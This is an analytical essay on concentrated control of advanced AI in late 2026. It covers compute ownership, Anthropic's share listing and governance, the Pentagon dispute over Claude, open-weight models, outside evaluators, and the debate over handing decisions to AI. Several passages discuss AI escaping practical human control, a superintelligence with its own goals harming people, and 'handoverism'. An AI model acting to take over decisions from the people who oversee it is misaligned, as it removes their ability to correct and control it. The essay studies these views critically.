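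The dockworkers and the writers kept some control over how employers use the technology. The hotel workers mainly won compensation for its effects, as the longshoremen had in 1960, and an employer that pays the compensation can go ahead with the machines. Control is worth more to workers if the technology keeps improving, because a fixed payment does not grow with the employer's savings. But control is also harder to keep. The East Coast dockworkers' contract expires in September 2030, and its ban on full automation will be difficult to renew if employers can run a port through a long strike by then.

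## Who controls advanced AI in late 2026

Employers choose how their staff use AI, but most choose among models that a handful of companies train and offer on their own terms. Control over computing power, training, terms of use and the company that makes the model can lie with different people. When a hospital uses Anthropic's model Claude, for example, Amazon may own the data centre where the model runs. Anthropic trained the model, and its terms of use list what customers may not do with it. A trust and seven founders choose Anthropic's directors, who can replace the company's managers.

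### Chips, data centres and training costs

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures count chips by location, regardless of who owns them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own a large part of the American total. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly rented their computing power, though Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, sees such developers becoming operators of huge data centres themselves.

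Most of the world's AI computing power is outside the largest data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites Epoch AI's count of just over 60 very large data centres, open or under construction, with computing power equal to about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips (an older chip that researchers use as a unit). Three of the 60 largest are in China. All the sites in the count together have about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. However, one company can own dozens of smaller sites, so the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of owners.

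Companies' shares of AI computing power can change quickly because most of that power is new. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 percent, of all the computing power ever sold. A company would soon have a small share if it stopped buying chips, and would have a large one if it could outspend the others for two years.

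Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects the two companies to account for half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. Half of the new capacity would not give them most of the total unless they already held most of the old capacity, even though better chips make the old ones matter less. The forecast depends on their share of new chips continuing to rise in 2028.

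Training a leading model also costs far more than it used to. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that its GPT-4 model had cost more than $100 million to train, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. Neither company publishes the cost of its newest models, but Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). These figures include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate the cost of training.

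Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so large developers can spread that cost over more customers than small ones can, as large car makers did with research. A newcomer would need investors willing to pay for several expensive models before it had many customers.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors before it sold shares to the public, and still had $131 billion of it. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, well above what it spent on computing. Leading developers can increasingly pay for new models from sales, which makes them less dependent on investors and harder for a newcomer to catch.

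AI developers depend more on their suppliers. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to $417 billion in future leases of computing equipment and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). A month later, its commitments of all kinds came to about $900 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), of which about $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not demand for its models keeps growing, so a bad year could give its suppliers considerable influence over it.

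### What Anthropic's share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The shares sold to the public are roughly 6 percent of the company.

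The listing gave Anthropic's founders more control. The company's leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They now hold, through a jointly owned company, a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no right to profits. All ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, however many Anthropic issues.

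Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the seven founders own a little over 9 percent of the company, but they control more than half of the general vote. They will keep that vote even if they give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do. The public's votes can decide a question only if the founders fail to agree, because the special share then follows the split among ordinary shareholders.

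The founders still cannot choose most of the board, because the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company. The trust currently has four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one vacant seat. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so neither investors nor the public can vote them out.

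This arrangement should protect the company from shareholders who want profit above all else. If the founders' three directors wanted to release a dangerous model and the trust's four objected, the four would win. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good company management, with little to do with AI safety. Eleven people (seven founders and four trustees) currently hold the deciding votes in one of the world's most valuable companies. If fewer than three founders remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days, their special share disappears and the trust becomes more powerful.

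The largest outside owners hold shares without general voting rights. After the sale, Amazon had 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, and the seven private buyers, which included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also received non-voting shares. Zinner notes that suppliers have other rights under their contracts, which cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing they have promised and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Google could have conflicting interests, however, because it supplies Anthropic's chips, owns part of the company and competes with it.

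### Who has the votes at other companies

Many of the leading American developers separate share ownership from decision-making. The table shows Anthropic's current position and what the other companies disclosed in 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Who has the deciding votes | What other owners have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of the general vote | Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9% |
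| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the board | Microsoft had about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring, and the foundation about 26% |
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | One class of public shares has no vote |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes and 13% of the stock | Public shares have one vote each, his special shares ten |
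| xAI | Elon Musk, through his control of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | Other SpaceX shareholders cannot outvote him |

Zuckerberg and Musk have the most personal control. Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote together, and neither runs Google day to day. At OpenAI no shareholder has a majority, and the foundation's directors could in principle replace the chief executive even if every investor objected.

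In November 2023, the non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company was worth little without its staff, who could work elsewhere the following week.

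That is a good example of leverage inside an AI company, but such leverage may not last. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers. If it also takes over most of the research, employees' threats to resign will have much less effect, and the people with formal votes will be freer to use them. Anthropic's employees at least have some votes, through a class of shares that counts only on certain matters.

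### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

The government is a customer of these companies as well as their regulator. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account.

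On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Officials said Anthropic could alter its models and worried that it might disable Claude during an operation. They cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote off switch.

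Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have so far reached different conclusions about them. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked two wider measures, President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's rule that companies working for the military could not deal with Anthropic at all, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

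On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that motive did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for sabotage and deception, and that a contractor openly enforcing its terms was doing neither. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

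On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

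Unlike the tractor makers, Anthropic still influences what its customers can do after a sale, because they depend on it for each new version and it can train limits into the model. Hegseth and the judges in the majority treated this control as the danger. The concentration argument is about this kind of lasting power.

So far neither side has been able to impose its terms on the other. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost the military as a customer, which it says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Investors still valued it at $1.5 trillion two months after the appeal ruling. The department lost access to Claude but can buy from others. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day of Hegseth's deadline, and Altman said it respected limits on the same two uses.

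Competition tends to help the buyer in such disputes. Suppose four developers could supply a system for some controversial use and each has a 70 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so the buyer finds a willing supplier about three times in four. With a single dominant developer, the buyer would succeed only 30 percent of the time. Spreading control among more companies thus makes it harder for any one of them to prevent a particular use of AI, which may be good or bad depending on the buyer and the purpose.

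### Open-weight models and China's export rules

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its developer later decides. The strongest of these models are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones, but they are already quite capable. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

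Catching up costs less than leading, because others have already shown what works. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, though this left out earlier experiments and the price of its chips. Cheap models a few months behind the leading ones limit what American companies can charge for most work. They also weaken those companies' control over terms of use, since a customer who dislikes Anthropic's rules can run a slightly worse model without those rules.

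Running a model on a large scale still takes many chips. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw it. But a company that wants to run a million copies at once needs a data centre, so it needs the approval of whoever owns the chips and of the government where the chips are. Open-weight models therefore spread control over training and terms of use much more widely than control over computing power.

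The leading companies may also be further ahead than their public models suggest. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, comparing an open-weight model with the best public one would understate their lead. A company that withheld a model because it was dangerous would also keep the model's benefits to itself, even if nobody there wanted more power.

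The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, suspects that the wish for power plays a larger part. He argues that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow would help those companies. But Duncan worries most about cheap, AI-powered hacking of old infrastructure, much of which has no encryption. The Firefox test suggests that he is right to worry, but it also supports limits on the open models he wants to protect.

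On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne (2026) in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk (2026) in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

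The draft does not affect today's open models, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. But it could let Chinese officials restrict the next generation. Much of the world's protection against a few American companies depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models, and therefore on a government that the models' users do not elect. The United States has similar power over hardware and has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022.

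### Inspectors without a vote

Outside evaluators gained much better access to the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six staff of the non-profit METR would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

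A bank regulator can order a bank to stop doing something, but METR can only publish what it finds. In a review that same October, it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that the report could not rule out models with harmful aims of their own. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low. If it had judged the risk to be high, Anthropic would have decided how to respond.

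Publication can still affect decisions by informing customers, investors and lawmakers. A company that ignored a damning report would have to explain itself to them, which may prevent some bad decisions. But METR's access depends on the companies' consent, and it has no legal right to stay if Anthropic withdraws that consent.

### Who chooses what an AI system aims for

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks the debate about AI should start with who chooses its objectives. In an extract from his book *The Means of Prediction* that Literary Hub published, he describes AI as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable quantity. In most cases, that quantity is chosen by the owners of what he calls the means of prediction, which are data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy.

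A small example shows why the choice matters more than the quality of the software. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to choose between two ways of scheduling operations. Plan A costs $1 million and patients wait 30 days on average. Plan B costs $1.2 million and they wait 10 days. The system picks the plan with the lower total of

cost + w × days of waiting

where w is the amount the hospital is willing to spend to shorten the average wait by a day. If w is $5,000, plan A scores $1.15 million and plan B $1.25 million, so the system chooses A. If w is $20,000, the scores are $1.6 million and $1.4 million, and it chooses B. The decision changes at $10,000. A more capable system would find better plans, but it could not determine the right value of w, on which the hospital's owners and patients may well disagree.

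Kasy concludes that the main problem with AI is conflict between people over objectives, and that AI systems failing to pursue the objectives people give them is usually a lesser problem. He proposes democratic control at several levels, from the workplace to the whole world. His account best fits systems with a simple target, such as a news feed that maximises clicks on advertisements. At least three parties affect what a general model like Claude aims for, and no single line of code contains its objective. Its developer trains it in several stages, a business customer then gives it instructions, and an individual user asks it for something.

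Kasy also plays down the chance that AI produces outcomes nobody chose. Developers still have imperfect control over how their models behave, and whoever sets an objective decides the outcome only if the system pursues it. This does not refute his point about conflicts of interest, because an AI system that reliably followed its owner's instructions could still harm other people.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new machinery has no natural tendency to benefit everyone. People with power choose which machines to develop, and they tend to choose ones that suit their own interests unless workers or voters can push back. The history of numerical control, in which managers and the Air Force had more influence than machinists, fits their argument well.

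In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate a decision into prediction, which AI can supply, and judgement, which means deciding how much each outcome matters. They argue that cheaper predictions can change which people exercise judgement, but that machines do not gain power by making predictions. In the hospital example, doctors, managers or the software supplier might set w.

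One example is Flint, Michigan, where researchers built a model to predict which homes had lead water pipes. In 2017, crews who followed its predictions found lead at most of the homes where they dug. The city then stopped using the model, partly because residents wanted crews to dig in every neighbourhood, and in 2018 only about 15 percent of excavations found lead. A court settlement led the city to use the model again. The model had not changed, and politicians, residents and a court decided how Flint would use it, rather than the model's owners.

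On concentrated control, the main disagreement between Acemoglu and Gans is over whether the people who use AI keep making the judgements. Flint's officials could ignore the model because they set their own priorities. A small business that relies on an AI agent for purchasing, advertising and hiring may keep the developer's default settings because changing them takes time and expertise. The business would still have the right to decide, but the developer would make many of its decisions. Gans's distinction shows that this need not happen, but Acemoglu's history gives reason to expect it where users have little bargaining power.

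### A few owners or a contest?

At each of the leading American AI developers, between one person and about a dozen hold the deciding votes. "A few people" is a more accurate description of who controls AI than "a few owners", because control does not always follow ownership. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than all seven founders together but has no general vote, while trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors. Millions of people own shares in Google or Meta but have no realistic chance of outvoting the founders.

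These people compete with one another, and governments can overrule them on some questions, so control is better described as a contest among a small number of companies and states. This supports the concentration argument's premise that few people control AI, since the premise does not require them to cooperate. But it counts against the conclusion that those few decide what happens to everyone else, at least for now. No single developer can set the price of AI or block a particular use by refusing to supply it. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits but could not make the company accept its terms.

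Competition can also prevent good decisions. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If each rival reasons the same way, they may all develop AI faster than any of them would choose. Everyone else would then live with a result that nobody had decided on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few people are in control.

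Outsiders can influence the contest over advanced AI mainly through governments. American voters can elect a Congress that regulates AI companies, and judges can restrain a defence secretary, as one did in August. People in most other countries have no vote in the United States or China, which have the leading developers and over 80 percent of the computing power. Their governments can regulate what companies sell in their markets but have little say over what those companies build.

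The present balance could also end quickly. A developer whose internal models began to do most of its research might pull away from rivals that are now only months behind. Most of the world's computing power is less than a year old, so a company with better models and more revenue could gain a much larger share of the world's chips within two or three years. A government could take control of its country's developers, which would leave fewer independent parties able to refuse.

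## What those in control might do with people they do not need

By 1960 Americans could easily have afforded to keep the horses they no longer needed. If a horse cost $300 a year to feed and look after (an invented figure), another 20 million horses would have cost $6 billion, just over 1 percent of what the country produced that year. Many people were fond of horses, but they spent the money on other things. The last premise of the concentration argument is that the few who control AI will use it as they see fit, but it doesn't specify what they would choose. They might look after everyone else very well, or they might choose not to, as Americans did with horses.

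### Why fondness did not save most horses

The historian Matthew Lowenstein explains the fall in horse numbers through opportunity cost, the value of what else people could have done with the same resources. A horse needs land for its feed whether or not it works. While it works, its labour justifies that use of the land. Once a machine does the work, affection is the owner's only reason to keep the horse, while other uses of the land become more valuable as technology improves.

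Suppose a farmer would pay up to $100 a year to keep her old horse for company, and the three acres that feed it could each earn $30 a year under another crop. Keeping the horse costs her $90 a year in lost income, so she keeps it. If better seed and machinery raise the earnings to $50 an acre, the horse costs her $150 a year and she gives it up, although she likes it as much as before.

Lowenstein is writing about a future superintelligence with goals of its own. It could harm people without disliking them, because it had other uses for the land and energy they depend on. He argues that neither trade nor competition among several superintelligences would be likely to protect people. Comparative advantage did not protect horses, because even their best work could earn less than their upkeep, and trade would fail people for the same reason. Competing AIs would all seek the same resources,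 much as competing farmers all sought land for crops they could sell.

But the farmer might also grow richer and be willing to pay $300 for the horse's company. Something like this happened after 1960, when more Americans could afford to ride for pleasure. The American Horse Council, a trade association, estimated that the country had 9.2 million horses in 2005, about three times as many as in 1960. That was still about a third of the peak number, although the human population had nearly tripled since the peak.

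Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they argue that most of the remaining horses are there because people like them, and that a similar collapse in the human population, by 80 percent or more, would be the worst event in history. They add that even fewer horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. To survive, people would therefore have to stay useful to a superintelligence or matter to it for their own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither if companies rush to build one.

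They also describe the horses' decline as a "massive upsurge in death", which is misleading because most of the decline came from breeders producing fewer colts. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so their numbers would not fall the same way just because an owner stopped needing them. The point about artificial horses is stronger, and it applies to human owners too. A rich person who no longer needs workers may still want company, admirers or an audience, but AI could supply some of that as well.

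Otherwise, both arguments are about an AI that makes the decisions and may not care about people at all. Human owners have more reasons to provide for other people than farmers had to provide for horses.

### Five reasons to provide for people

Affection is the most dependable of these reasons, but it reaches few people. Farmers who kept old horses out of attachment kept their own and did not pay for the care of others. If 10,000 people shared control of AI and each provided for 500 relatives, friends and former employees, they would support 5 million people, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's population. Unlike horses, the recipients could pass some of the money on to people they cared about, but anyone with no link to the original 10,000 would still get nothing.

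People can feel a moral duty to strangers. Britain passed a law against cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, and American states later passed similar laws. These laws limited how owners could treat their horses but did not oblige anyone to keep one. Most people think they owe other people much more than freedom from cruelty, and would consider it monstrous to let someone starve in a country with plenty of food.

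Public spending shows how far this sense of duty has reached. Rich countries spend around 8 percent of national output on public pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working, and about 0.3 percent of national income on foreign aid, although aid recipients are usually much poorer. Pensioners' votes cannot explain the whole difference, because pensioners also paid into the system and many voters are related to one or expect to become one. But the gap suggests that owners who felt only ordinary duty towards strangers might give them very little.

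Law protects people far better than it protected horses, which were property that an owner could sell or kill. Nobody may kill a person for being unproductive, and many people have a legal claim to a pension or benefits. But these protections depend on enforcement. The contracts that were supposed to stop Southern landlords from evicting tenants failed because they were not enforced. Law would restrain the owners of AI as long as courts and police could act against them and the owners could not rewrite it.

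Unlike horse owners, the owners of AI have reason to fear unrest, as Oman's ruler did. Better surveillance and weapons would give them less to fear.

Concern for their reputation already affects how AI executives talk. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they fear it adds to a public backlash. These executives need to keep customers and persuade politicians. An owner who needed to do neither would have less to lose from a bad reputation, though many rich people also care how history will remember them.

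Concern for reputation also deters cruelty more than it deters neglect. Neighbours might have thought badly of a farmer who starved his horse, but hardly anyone would have blamed him for not breeding another. Similarly, an owner who suddenly stopped paying a million people would cause a scandal, but one who let the payments fall 3 percent a year behind the cost of living might never make the news, even though the payments would lose nearly half their value in twenty years (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

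### Support gets cheaper as output grows

On the optimistic view, the owners of AI would not need very strong reasons to provide for people whose labour they do not need. They would have families and live among fellow citizens under laws they did not write. Most would presumably prefer that nobody was destitute, as long as preventing it did not cost them too much, and economic growth could make it cheap.

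Suppose an economy produces Y and the number of people stays the same. Paying everyone today's average income costs Y in total. If AI raises output to g times its present level, the cost as a share of output is

Y ÷ (g × Y) = 1/g

When g is 10, the cost is 10 percent. The table shows the cost at other values of g and how long the economy would take to reach each one at two growth rates, both much faster than those of rich countries today.

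| Output compared with today (g) | Cost of paying everyone today's average income | Years at 7% growth | Years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | 24 | 9 |
| 10 | 10% | 34 | 13 |
| 50 | 2% | 58 | 21 |

Average income here means total output divided by the number of people, which is more than most households live on. A less generous payment of half today's average would take 5 percent of output when g is 10.

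Lowenstein's argument implies a cost that the formula leaves out. People need land and energy, but data centres and robot factories need them too and could bid up their prices. Suppose half of people's spending goes on goods that depend heavily on land or energy, and those goods triple in price relative to everything else. Today's standard of living would then cost 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2 times today's income. With g at 10, support would take 20 percent of output instead of 10 percent. That is still affordable, but the cost would keep rising if land and energy became scarcer faster than output grew.

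Owners might be able to pay and still be unwilling, as the horses of 1960 show. If the economy grew tenfold, a tenth of its output would equal everything it produces today. Owners would see a small bill if they looked at the percentage, but might see an enormous one if they thought about what else they could do with the money. Someone who wants a larger yacht will run out of uses for money fairly soon, but an owner who wants to settle other planets, or to build a more capable AI than a rival has, may never have enough.

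The calculation weakens one pessimistic claim, that owners would need to be unusually kind to support people they do not need. If output grows tenfold and prices do not rise too much, ordinary decency might be enough, at least towards people in the owners' own country. Foreigners would have more reason to worry, judging by the figures for aid.

### Gifts and rights

An income that depends on someone's goodwill is worth less than the same income held as a right. Suppose a company pays everyone $50,000 a year and there is a 5 percent chance each year that its owners stop. The chance that the payments last thirty years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. Governments also cut benefits that people have a right to, but they usually have to pass a law first, and the people affected can go to court or vote against the government.

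People who know that an owner could cut off their support have a reason to avoid criticising that owner, even if the support never stops and the owner never threatens anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence "domination". In his account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

Many horses today live longer and more comfortable lives than the streetcar horses of the 1880s, but only because their owners choose to keep them. According to Mills, Elon Musk recently repeated his view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Even a well-kept pet has no say in what happens to it, so the conclusion of the concentration argument would apply to people in that position however well they lived.

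### Would owners stay in control?

Competition may make it expensive for owners to be generous. A farmer who kept his horses out of affection had to sell his corn at the same price as neighbours who had bought tractors. Suppose two AI companies of equal size each earn 10 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests all of its earnings, while the other gives away a fifth and grows at 8 percent. After thirty years, the first is 17.4 times its original size and the second 10.1 times, so the second has 37 percent of their combined capital instead of half.

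The generous owners are still ten times richer than when they started, and could support far more people. They are worse off only relative to their rival, which would matter most if the larger company could use its size to take the smaller one's customers, chips or political influence. A tax on both companies would remove the disadvantage, provided neither could avoid it by moving abroad.

Competition could also push owners to hand more of their decisions to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", observing that organisations do better when they rely more on AI and end up giving it more of themselves, whatever they set out to do. Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code by September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).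 People at Anthropic still decide what to build. But if a company's AI made 10,000 decisions a day and its owners could check 50, they would see one in 200 and would probably need AI to choose which ones.

Company law is still written for companies run by people. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, every director must be human. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate to use when signing contracts, spending money and delegating tasks to other AIs. They want the company to be accountable, so it would have an identifiable owner and assets that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run companies of this kind to lose their money and disappear.

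That selection would favour companies that keep and use resources well, which may have little to do with what their owners would have chosen. Anthropic's founders hold control rights far larger than their share of the profits, but the owners of these companies could end up in the opposite position, with a right to the profits and little practical control. They might still be able to replace the AI manager, but they would have to notice that something was wrong and find a replacement they understood better.

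Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people in the industry overestimate how soon AI will displace them. In an October lecture at Harvard, he pointed out that joblessness is much lower than they would have predicted five or ten years ago if someone had described today's AI to them. He said he would change his mind if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people, and that many basic principles of liberalism might then "have to go out the window", The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports.

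If AI systems did come to make the important decisions, Lowenstein's argument would apply directly, and much of the optimistic case would no longer hold. An AI has no relatives among the people it provides for and does not expect to depend on a pension in old age. It might still treat people well if its developers had trained it to care about them, but developers do not yet know how to ensure that training has this result.

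### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people in the industry would welcome this outcome, provided the AI was benevolent. Parekh explains that the essayist Scott Alexander separates two ideas that critics often confuse. "Successionism" is the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth, even at human expense. "Handoverism" puts human interests first but holds that AI in positions of control might serve them best. Alexander rejects successionism but finds handoverism plausible.

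Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026) brought the second idea to a wider audience. Teslo, a scientist and writer, describes a man at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome but could see no other, and that this one was better than everyone dying. She objects that people in such a future would be "comfortably maintained" but would not decide where their civilisation was going, and that most of humanity would never have consented to it.

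Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate may be far off, since it comes from one person's conversations over a short period. Ball describes the same mood differently, as a "silent consensus" that AI will end up running institutions. He says he despises this consensus, and that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

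Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang denied that this path was inevitable and wanted technology that gave everyone more agency.

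Three days later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems would give out resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

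Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, but Axios stood by its report. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

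In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. This goes further than opposing a handover in principle, because a company that kept to such a limit would have to hold back some of its own models.

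Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei when he says he does not support a handover to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that he does, given his earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements, but thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. Apart from not building superintelligence, he considers every plan he knows of for keeping people in charge of it unstable or worse.

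The three executives' public positions differ less than the headlines suggest. All three say that people should govern, and all three run or help run companies that sell AI to do more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for a self-driving car, whose passenger still chooses where to go. It is harder to apply to a system that decides a million benefit claims a year. Deciding claims is a task in his sense, but if officials check only 1 percent of them, the system in effect decides who receives an income.

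Keeping people in control of AI would also not settle which people have control. An AI that always obeyed its owners would satisfy most of what the executives said in November, and such an AI is also the premise of the concentration argument. Wang goes further in wanting all people to have more agency. Mark Zuckerberg's August essay also goes further, proposing "delivering superintelligence to everyone" and objecting to an extreme concentration of power. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, so they could not make him follow that proposal.

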